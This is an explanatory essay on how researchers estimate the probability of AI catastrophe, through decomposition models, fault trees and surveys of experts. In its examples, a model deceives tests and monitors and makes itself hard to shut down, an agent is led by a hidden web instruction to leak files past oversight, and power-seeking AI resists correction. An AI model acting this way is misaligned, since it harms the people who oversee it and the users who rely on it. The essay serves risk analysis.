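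The dispute is about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. The case for doing so looks stronger. Humanity might well have died out, and was more likely to if the risk was high, so its survival is evidence about the risk even though nobody would have been around to record its extinction. An investor who averages only the surviving funds makes a different mistake, because the closed funds existed and could have been counted. Any bias from this effect is strongest for catastrophes that leave no survivors, whereas a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would have left plenty of people to write about it. The dispute matters little for AI in practice, because the record is too short to support a low estimate of the risk, with or without a correction.

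### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument is also based on the observer's position, but its conclusion is about the future. Gott's version counts years. Another version, associated with Brandon Carter and John Leslie, treats each person as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. There is then a 95% chance that the people born so far make up at least 5% of the total. If about 120 billion people have been born, the total is probably below 2.4 trillion. At 130 million births a year, humanity would reach that total in about 17,500 years.

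At the same level of confidence, Gott's version predicts that humanity will last at most another 3.8 million years, 19 times its past. The two versions differ only in whether they count years or births, yet their answers differ by a factor of more than 200.

Critics also question the random draw. One objection is that if a person's existence counts as evidence at all, it favours hypotheses on which more people exist, since more people means more chances to be one of them. A future with ten times as many humans makes an early place in the order of births ten times less likely, but the person's existence also supports that future ten times as strongly. The two effects cancel exactly, so the argument gives no reason to expect an early end.

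## How is a catastrophe broken into steps that can be estimated?

Because past events provide little evidence about the chance of an AI catastrophe, many researchers use a method called decomposition. They describe the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, estimate the probability of each one and combine the results. They hope that people can judge a narrow question, such as whether a company would notice a fault before releasing a system, more reliably than they can judge whether AI will destroy humanity.

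The simplest version is a chain in which every step has to happen. For three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The vertical bar means "given". Every factor after P(A) is a conditional estimate, which assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

Suppose an AI model has a dangerous tendency. The developer's tests might miss it, monitoring software might miss it once the model is in use, and the developer might fail to shut the model down in time. An analyst who looks at each failure separately might give each a probability of 30%. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But a model that can deceive a test can probably deceive a monitor, and one that has deceived both has had time to make itself hard to shut down. If the monitor has a 60% chance of failing after the tests have failed, and the shutdown has an 80%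 chance of failing after both, the chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 14.4%. That is more than five times as high, even though the overall probability of each failure could still be 30%.

### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

A chain has only one route to the catastrophe, while a fault tree can have many. The analyst puts the failure at the top and works down through its causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one is enough.

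In an invented example, an AI agent might leak a company's confidential files. A leak requires the agent to try to send the files out AND the safeguards to fail. The agent might try because an attacker has hidden an instruction in a web page it reads, OR because it has misunderstood its task. The safeguards fail only if an automated monitor AND a human reviewer both miss the attempt. If the chance of an attempt in a given month is 4% from a hidden instruction and 1% from a misunderstanding, the OR gate gives 1 − 0.96 × 0.99, or about 5%. If the monitor misses 10% of attempts and the reviewer 20%, the AND gate for the safeguards gives 10% × 20%, or 2%. The chance of a leak is then about 5% × 2%, or 0.1% a month. The company can also use the tree to choose between precautions. Halving the monitor's miss rate would halve the risk, while eliminating misunderstandings would cut it by only about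 a fifth.

In an event tree, the analyst starts from an initial event and works forward to its possible outcomes. Suppose the agent has started sending files. The monitor blocks it immediately in 90% of cases. In 80% of the remaining cases, the reviewer notices after a few files have gone, and in the rest nobody notices. The outcomes are no loss (90%), a small leak (8%) and a large leak (2%). An event tree helps answer Baum's question about how severe the aftermath of an event would be.

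*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives a simple breakdown of a sudden loss of control. The hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that it makes bioweapons and drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Most of the proposed precautions apply at the beginning, when developers could still halt the work.

Both leak calculations treat the monitor and the reviewer as independent. A Bayesian network can drop that assumption by including factors that affect both. Suppose 10% of attempts take an unfamiliar form that is harder for either of them to spot.

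| | Familiar attempts (90%) | Unfamiliar attempts (10%) | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor misses | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Reviewer misses | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| Both miss | 0.75% | 35.75% | 4.25% |

Each safeguard's overall miss rate is the same as before, but the chance that both fail has risen from 2% to 4.25%. An analyst can also reason backwards through the network. If the monitor has missed an attempt, the chance that the attempt was unfamiliar rises from 10% to 55%, and the chance that the reviewer will miss it too rises from 20% to 42.5%.

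Beard and colleagues cite a proof that every fault tree has an equivalent Bayesian network, so a network can represent anything a fault tree can. But it can be much less convenient, because a variable with ten yes-or-no causes may need 1,024 separate probabilities. Tests of AI systems can now supply a few of these probabilities, but someone usually has to estimate those for the later steps of a catastrophe by judgement.

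### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, broke the loss of control over AI into a chain of steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Power is useful for almost any goal, so such a system with faulty goals might try to gain power over people and resist correction.

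| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
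| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for feasibility was Carlsmith's own forecast, informed by Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion. His main doubt about incentives was that collections of specialised tools might do the same work without any system that plans and understands power.

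Carlsmith found the relative difficulty of building safe systems especially hard to judge. Developers select systems that behave well on a measurable test, but they don't directly control the goals that produce the behaviour. On the other hand, a system with imperfect goals only has to behave acceptably in the situations it actually meets, and ordinary testing should expose many faults before release.

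Carlsmith expected that if safe systems turned out to be much harder to build, less careful developers would use unsafe ones anyway and put pressure on the rest. Smaller accidents might prompt the world to act before the damage reached a trillion dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Even damage on that scale is far from a permanent loss of human power, so Carlsmith gave humanity a 60% chance of stopping the process at that point. He said he had not thought very much about the 95% in the last row, which depends on a value judgement as well as a forecast.

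In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the individual premises. Anyone who thinks that progress since 2021 has settled both feasibility and incentives can set those probabilities in the table to 100%, which brings the total to 9.9%. But the other probabilities might have to change too. Carlsmith had noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on safety, and researchers will have less time if powerful systems arrive early.

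Even in 2021, Carlsmith's central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations came to mind. Using low values for all the premises gave about 1%, and using high values gave about 40%. Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying extremes exaggerates the uncertainty, because extreme values seldom occur together. Carlsmith got a narrower range by drawing the values at random, but noted that this missed some of the correlations between premises. Someone who is too optimistic about one premise may well be too optimistic about all of them.

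In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay-contest entry, Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and argued that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty in a chain of steps spans several orders of magnitude. Bates preferred to report that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. For example, if an analyst thinks a step's true chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the mean is about 5%, but there is a 50% probability that the true chance is about fifty times lower. The mean is still the correct figure for someone who only wants the probability that the step will happen.

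### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) maps a more specific scenario, in which people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. Successive versions become superintelligent, meaning significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. One of them then gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and causes a catastrophe.

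The tree has six conditions near the top, and all must hold for this catastrophe to occur, so preventing any one would prevent it. Three give an AI the power to do harm: superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, someone builds the seed AI, and containment fails. The other three concern its behaviour: human attempts to give it safe goals fail, it does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

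The tree branches into alternatives lower down. A seed AI could have a new design or be a digital copy of a human brain, which would require scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the simulation. Barrett and Baum divided attempts to give the AI safe goals into those that rely on mathematical proof, those that rely on training the AI while it improves, and any others. Each could fail in five ways: nobody tries, the theory is wrong, the implementation has a bug, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each failure could come before or during self-improvement, which makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 places where more safety research might help.

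Barrett and Baum marked such opportunities on the diagram with boxes for decisions, a convention from influence diagrams (Bayesian networks that include choices). For instance, review boards for risky research might be more effective against large dedicated projects than against an AI that emerges from a network already in use.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they thought that doing so rigorously would take much more research. In places they were also unsure of the logic. For example, they didn't know whether an AI's goals would become unsafe only if the measures built in beforehand and those applied during self-improvement both failed, or whether either failure would be enough. If each has an independent 50% chance of failing, the probability of unsafe goals is 25% if both must fail (an AND gate) and 75% if either failure is enough (an OR gate). They labelled the gate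 "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each version a probability. With equal weights, the result would be 50%. Most diagrams show one gate or the other, which hides this kind of doubt about whether the model is right.

The tree also depends on how catastrophe is defined. For their model, Barrett and Baum assumed that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, though they did not commit to that view. Carlsmith gave a 95% probability to nearly the opposite claim, that a permanent and unintended loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. The same future could therefore count as a catastrophe in one model but not the other.

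### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turned the question around and asked what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They found four main possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
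- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

Any one of these four is enough for humanity to survive, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. An assessor estimates the chance that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiplies those chances to get the probability of destruction. "Destroyed" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It does not cover a future in which AI holds political control but leaves people largely free in their private lives.

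Cappelen and colleagues illustrated the method with several imaginary assessors. Each percentage in the middle columns is the chance of success if everything to its left has failed.

| Assessor | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
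| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, though their estimates for each possibility differ by only a factor of nine. Their estimates of the chance of survival, 34% and 99.99%, differ by a factor of about three. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe the 6,561-fold gap as a gap in the chance of survival.

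They concluded that the risk is at least about 5% and supported this with a simple calculation. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will arrive. To keep the total risk below 5%, that person must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will succeed if it does.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone should be so confident. A technical plateau would have to hold despite heavy investment and the use of AI to improve AI. A ban would need worldwide agreement even though each country would gain by breaking it. Alignment could fail because AI systems and humans compete for resources, or because the systems' goals conflict with human plans to control them. They accept that rivals can coexist, as nation-states do, but argue that states deter one another partly because their power is comparable.

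Their case against oversight depends heavily on the period they consider, the next few thousand years, over which even small risks accumulate. A steady risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 86% over 2,000 years. They expect people to keep building more powerful systems as long as the existing ones seem safe, so that new dangers sometimes outpace the safeguards. This worry is reasonable, but the long period makes their 5% a much weaker claim than Carlsmith's 5% by 2070, because a reader could accept theirs and still think the danger this century is small.

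The four possibilities also call for different policies. If a ban is the best hope, for example, an accident could save lives in the long run by prompting governments to act. Cappelen and colleagues recommend preparing to use accidents in this way, but not causing them. Someone with more hope in oversight would instead put that effort into preventing accidents and detecting misaligned systems.

### Existential outcomes without a catastrophe

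Baum's formula has no obvious place for a gradual loss of human power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add a separate term for this. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let E be an existential outcome, which they define as human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Then

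P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

where Q is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes once the catastrophe has occurred. With invented numbers, a 10% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards contribute 2%. If there is also a 3% chance that humanity permanently loses its influence without any catastrophe, the total is 5%. An analyst who studied only disasters would miss more than half of the risk.

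The equation is true by the rules of probability, so it gives no information about how large the risk is, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate it. It helps prevent mistakes, such as estimating Q separately for each of the three outcomes and multiplying the results, which is wrong if the same damage could cause more than one of them. Another mistake is judging a policy by Q alone. Suppose a policy halves the 10% chance of catastrophe, mostly by preventing disasters from which humanity would have recovered, and the existential part of that chance falls from 2% to 1.5%. Q would fall from 80% to 70% even though the policy made the world safer.

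Sienicki and Sienicki also insist on separate evidence for each stage. For instance, research on power grids showing that failures can spread from one network to another is not evidence that civilisation could never recover. A failure to recover by a particular date would not prove that the loss was permanent, either.

### How the breakdown can bias the answer

Long chains tend to produce low estimates. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so each additional step lowers the product. Ten steps at 90% give 35%, and twenty give 12%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they may give a step its ordinary probability instead of its probability given those steps, as in the calculation that gave 2.7% instead of 14.4%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, calls this kind of error the "multiple stage fallacy".

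Carlsmith responded to the objection by restating the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. The agreement is weak reassurance, because Carlsmith had deliberately made the two sets of numbers consistent and doubted that the exercise removed much bias. Using fewer premises is also risky, because a single broad premise can hide several things that all have to go wrong.

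Listing many alternative paths to a catastrophe can make its estimated probability too high. An assessor may give a far-fetched path a 1% chance simply because it is on the list, and twenty independent paths at 1% each give an 18% chance that at least one occurs. According to Beard and colleagues, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom identified this effect, called "unpacking bias", as a likely problem in their own survey of catastrophic risks.

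Long lists cover more of what could happen, which is why *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* uses a partly branching model. It concludes that an existential catastrophe is about as likely if humans keep control of advanced AI as if they lose it. If that is right, a chain like Carlsmith's, which covers only loss of control, leaves out much of the risk.

No model can include a path that nobody has thought of. Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, points out that overlooking a way humanity could be destroyed makes the estimated risk too low, while overlooking a way it could survive makes the estimate too high. Dung therefore treats estimates like Carlsmith's as lower bounds and those based on survival stories as upper bounds, and recommends making both. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of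 the estimates must be wrong.

In Dung's example of a neglected way to survive, there are many powerful AI systems, and the others would stop any one of them from taking over. Adding a box marked "other" doesn't solve the problem of neglected scenarios, because nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't imagined. The same objection applies to the many "other" boxes in Barrett and Baum's tree.

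In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accepted that their method gives an upper bound and were happy to add Dung's scenario as a fifth possibility, but they doubted that the overestimate was large. They argued that someone who lists the reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness, a better invitation or a missing babysitter, will rarely be surprised by a reason not on the list. The comparison favours their method, because people know from experience why guests miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive or fail to survive extremely powerful AI.

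Dung's bounds also hold only if the probabilities inside each model are sound and the two kinds of estimate concern the same outcome. If Carlsmith's premises are too pessimistic, 5% is not a lower bound. Carlsmith also counts a permanent loss of human power, which Cappelen and colleagues would exclude if people kept enough freedom in their own lives.

### Finding the disagreement

Defenders of decomposition value it for showing the reasoning behind an estimate, rather than for the final number. Carlsmith asked readers to hold his figures "very lightly" but gave them because a phrase like "significant risk" is hard to dispute. Two people can both estimate 5% for opposite reasons. One may think that safe AI is very hard to build but that humanity would correct its mistakes, while the other thinks that safe AI is fairly easy to build but that any serious failure would be fatal. Their totals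 alone would not show why they want to spend money on different things.

Separate premises also let researchers collect evidence on each one. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises. This works less well when a premise is loosely worded. Carlsmith conceded that the premises were too imprecise for a prediction market, so two people who give different numbers for "much harder to build" may just interpret the phrase differently.

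In a "fast takeoff", a superintelligent AI gains overwhelming power within minutes to a couple of weeks. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, breaks this scenario into a chain of conditions. A superintelligent system must exist, and it must either already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly. It must then turn that knowledge into control quickly, have enough knowledge and control to cause a catastrophe, and misuse them quickly. Luuk writes that disagreements about fast takeoff "reduce to which link is implausible", and considers the rapid acquisition of knowledge about the physical world implausible because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is.

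In Luuk's simulation, an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, as they might be in software. When each test took a hundred times as long, as in a laboratory, the agent needed 902 units. This result follows largely from the simulation's assumption that greater intelligence never shortens a test. Someone who expects fast takeoff can challenge that assumption, for example by arguing that an AI could replace most laboratory experiments with accurate computer models.

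## What do surveys of AI researchers show?

One person usually supplies the probabilities in a chain like Carlsmith's, while surveys collect the judgements of hundreds or thousands of people who work on AI. In most surveys, respondents estimate the probability of the catastrophe as a whole instead of its steps. They answer only once, without seeing one another's reasons or having a chance to revise their answers.

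Early surveys were mainly about when advanced AI would arrive. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the median respondent to their 2012–2013 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some point between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts started the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which she repeated in 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, Grace described the 2024 results as "coming soon". Researchers were still using the 2023 answers for comparison in November 2026.

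*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round. In October 2023, the team wrote to around 20,000 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, 15% of those contacted. The team put most questions to a random subset of respondents, which kept the survey short and let them try several wordings of the same question.

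### The extinction questions

All respondents were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. Each respondent also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

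| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

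Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians but less so for the means. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave a higher mean than a separate group asked the general question. With groups this large, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a hundred times. The means differed in the same direction in 2022, at 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for the general question. Perhaps naming a specific mechanism raises estimates by making extinction easier to imagine, much as listing many paths to a catastrophe can inflate estimates of its probability.

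Adding "within the next 100 years" hardly lowered the estimates. Either respondents expect nearly all of the danger to come in that period, or they paid little attention to the time limit. The long-run question had the lowest mean of the four, even though it assumed that very powerful AI will exist, which should, if anything, raise the estimate. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have lowered it. The means differ by about a factor of two depending on the wording, so a difference between, say, 14% and 16% isn't very informative.

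Each mean is roughly two to three times its median because a minority of respondents give very high answers, while nobody can answer below 0%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) published the spread of answers in a preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It implies that at least a quarter of respondents to the general question answered 19% or more. Suppose that ten people answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 30 and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 14.8%. If the person who answered 80% had not responded, the mean would be 7.6% and the median would still be 5%.

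Both figures are legitimate. The median describes a typical researcher's opinion, while the mean suits someone who trusts every respondent equally and wants a single probability. But quoting only one can make the same survey look more or less alarming. Grey and Segerie, for example, give the 14.4% mean without the 5% median.

The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. A separate survey of 524 researchers in 2019 found a median of 2%. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean on the long-run question fell from 14% to 9%, even though respondents in 2023 expected high-level machine intelligence 13 years sooner. Answers to the general extinction question showed no such fall, so the lower mean is not enough to conclude that researchers had become less worried.

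### Who answers

With a response rate of 15%, the people who didn't reply could in principle greatly change the result. Of every 100 people contacted, 15 took part, and about 7 of those would have given at least 10% on the general extinction question. The true share could be anywhere from about 7%, if the other 85 would all have given less than 10%, to about 92%, if they would all have given at least 10%, and only indirect evidence can narrow that range.

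Grace presented such evidence in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team paid respondents to give people without strong views a reason to take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, which means few people can have quit when they reached the extinction questions.

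The most useful check is how much thought respondents had previously given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10% called this a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Some groups replied less often than others, but the effects seem small and don't all bias the results in the same direction. Women, who tended to expect less extreme outcomes, replied at about two-thirds of the average rate. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction.

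These checks make it unlikely that the median was 5% only because worried researchers were more likely to respond. They are weaker evidence about the mean, which a small group with very high estimates can raise. They also can't rule out that nonrespondents differ in some way that neither demographics nor interest in the subject reveals.

People who work on reducing these risks give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%, with individual answers ranging from 5% to 95%. People who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, so these figures reflect opinion within one community. The question also combined two outcomes that some respondents cared about distinguishing.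 One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even higher mean, 50.5%, from the audience at a public event at Harvard, who answered a question adapted from Grace's before the event began. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, but the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and had respondents choose a range instead of writing in a number. More than two years of AI progress had also passed between the surveys, and nobody can separate these effects using the totals alone.

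### Asking about worries instead of probabilities

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a survey from University College London, gave a very different impression of the same profession. The team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers, chosen at random from a large online archive, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Most respondents (87%) thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or are about equal to them.

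The 3% is consistent with a 5% median for extinction. A researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Because respondents named only their greatest worry, their answers don't show which concerns came second or third, or whether someone who named misinformation puts the chance of extinction at 10% or at zero.

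Grace's respondents ranked their concerns similarly. Of eleven scenarios, the spread of false information most often drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern, at 86%. A catastrophe from a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh by extreme concern. Respondents were also fairly optimistic, with 68% thinking good outcomes of high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones. The two surveys differ mainly in which question they emphasize.

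O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that Grace's survey treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, conceals how uncertain and divided they are, and comes from an organisation focused on existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, they value the answers to their own survey as evidence of how researchers perceive risk, not as predictions.

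The complaint about hidden disagreement is weak, because the published answers are spread over almost the whole scale. The complaint about privileged knowledge is stronger, and AI Impacts partly accepts it, calling the forecasts rough estimates. Grace defends collecting them for two reasons. First, the survey disproved the once-common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Second, governments that decide whether to speed up or regulate a technology already rely on guesses about its effects, so they may as well hear the guesses of people who know it well.

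The London survey also has a non-response problem. It offered no payment and reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, counting only the responses kept in the analysis.

### Why researchers disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements. The answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can switch off a badly behaved system, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself and gain control.

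Academics and safety researchers differed sharply on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.9 and safety researchers averaged 1.3. Even so, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea Carlsmith relied on, that power is useful for almost any goal. Field infers that clearer teaching of such concepts would help, but the correlation could equally arise because worried people read more about safety. The evidence is also thin, since only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme Field was affiliated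 with. Familiarity seems to matter less in Grace's survey. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, but those who had hardly thought about it still had a median of 5%.

### Does building AI help people forecast it?

AI researchers know what their systems can do and how fast they have improved. But the chance of extinction also depends on how companies, governments and armies behave. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may have no special knowledge of this and no particular skill at forecasting.

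AI researchers' forecasts of AI progress varied with how the question was asked. In 2023, their combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Another group answered a similar-sounding question, when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer was 2116. The format of the question also mattered. When respondents were given probabilities and asked for the matching years, their answers put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, compared with 34 years when they were given years and asked for probabilities.

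Respondents expected it to take 27 years, until about 2050, before AI had an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks in the survey. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, as the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). One early success doesn't refute the forecast, since even odds by 2050 leave some chance of success by 2026. It is still a poor sign for researchers' forecasts about the survival of humanity, which is much further from their expertise than mathematics is.

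Survey answers about small probabilities may also be unreliable, because people who rarely deal with them may write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw example odds for other rare events gave answers that were lower by close to a factor of a million than those who didn't. Grace and colleagues reply that AI researchers have more quantitative training, and that the respondents with the most practice in thinking about AI risk gave higher numbers. This reply is reasonable but indirect, and a proper test would be to show the same examples to a random half of the researchers.

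Skill at forecasting might lower risk estimates. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions) gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts.

### Estimates from individuals

Some researchers publish their own estimates, and several did so in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of risking human extinction by racing to build self-improving AI. His resignation drew attention to AI safety, according to *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), and other researchers backed his warning. Klainerman collected three of their estimates. Neel Nanda's appeared in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and Paul Christiano's statement appeared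 in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

| Researcher | Outcome | Probability | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | More than 10% | Ten years | Not reported |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction | At least 10% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction | About 50% | Not reported | Not reported |
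| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "Meaningful risk" | The very near term | Not reported |

Averaging these figures would not make sense, because they cover different periods and rest on different conditions. Williams's figure is about seven times Hubinger's, but spread evenly over their periods, Hubinger's comes to roughly 1% a year and Williams's to 33%. Williams's figure also assumes no regulation or slowdown. If, for illustration, either had an even chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, the overall risk would be 40%, and quoting 70% without the condition would badly misstate it.

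Earlier lists have the same defects. Grey and Segerie reproduce one that runs from less than 0.01%, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and they warn that people mean different things by "doom". Such lists show that prominent people disagree enormously, but not how many researchers hold each view, because people with striking opinions are more likely to publish a number and journalists are more likely to repeat it.

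Klainerman, a sceptic, regards confident predictions of extinction as irresponsible. He argues that current systems improve at objectives people set for them, and that nobody has demonstrated a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Hubinger and the others could accept his description of current systems and still expect future ones to be different.

Petitions and policy questions are sometimes quoted alongside these estimates. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. As a petition, it counts only the people who agree with it. In November 2026, Sandle, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier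 development. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% had preferred slower global progress over the next five years and 38% faster. Opinion may well have shifted, though the respondents and questions differed. Support for slowing down also doesn't indicate how likely a researcher thinks extinction is, since it might stem from concerns about jobs or cyberattacks.

### What language models answer

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk (2026) posed Grace's general extinction question to 241 language models from 33 developers, querying each model five times at every reasoning setting it offers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. In 88% of the models' answers, the most likely cause given was loss of control.

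The models' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 experts would be, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include Grace's results and many other published estimates. Their developers then trained them to answer in acceptable ways. About 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. If the models are largely repeating the same material, asking more of them adds little information.

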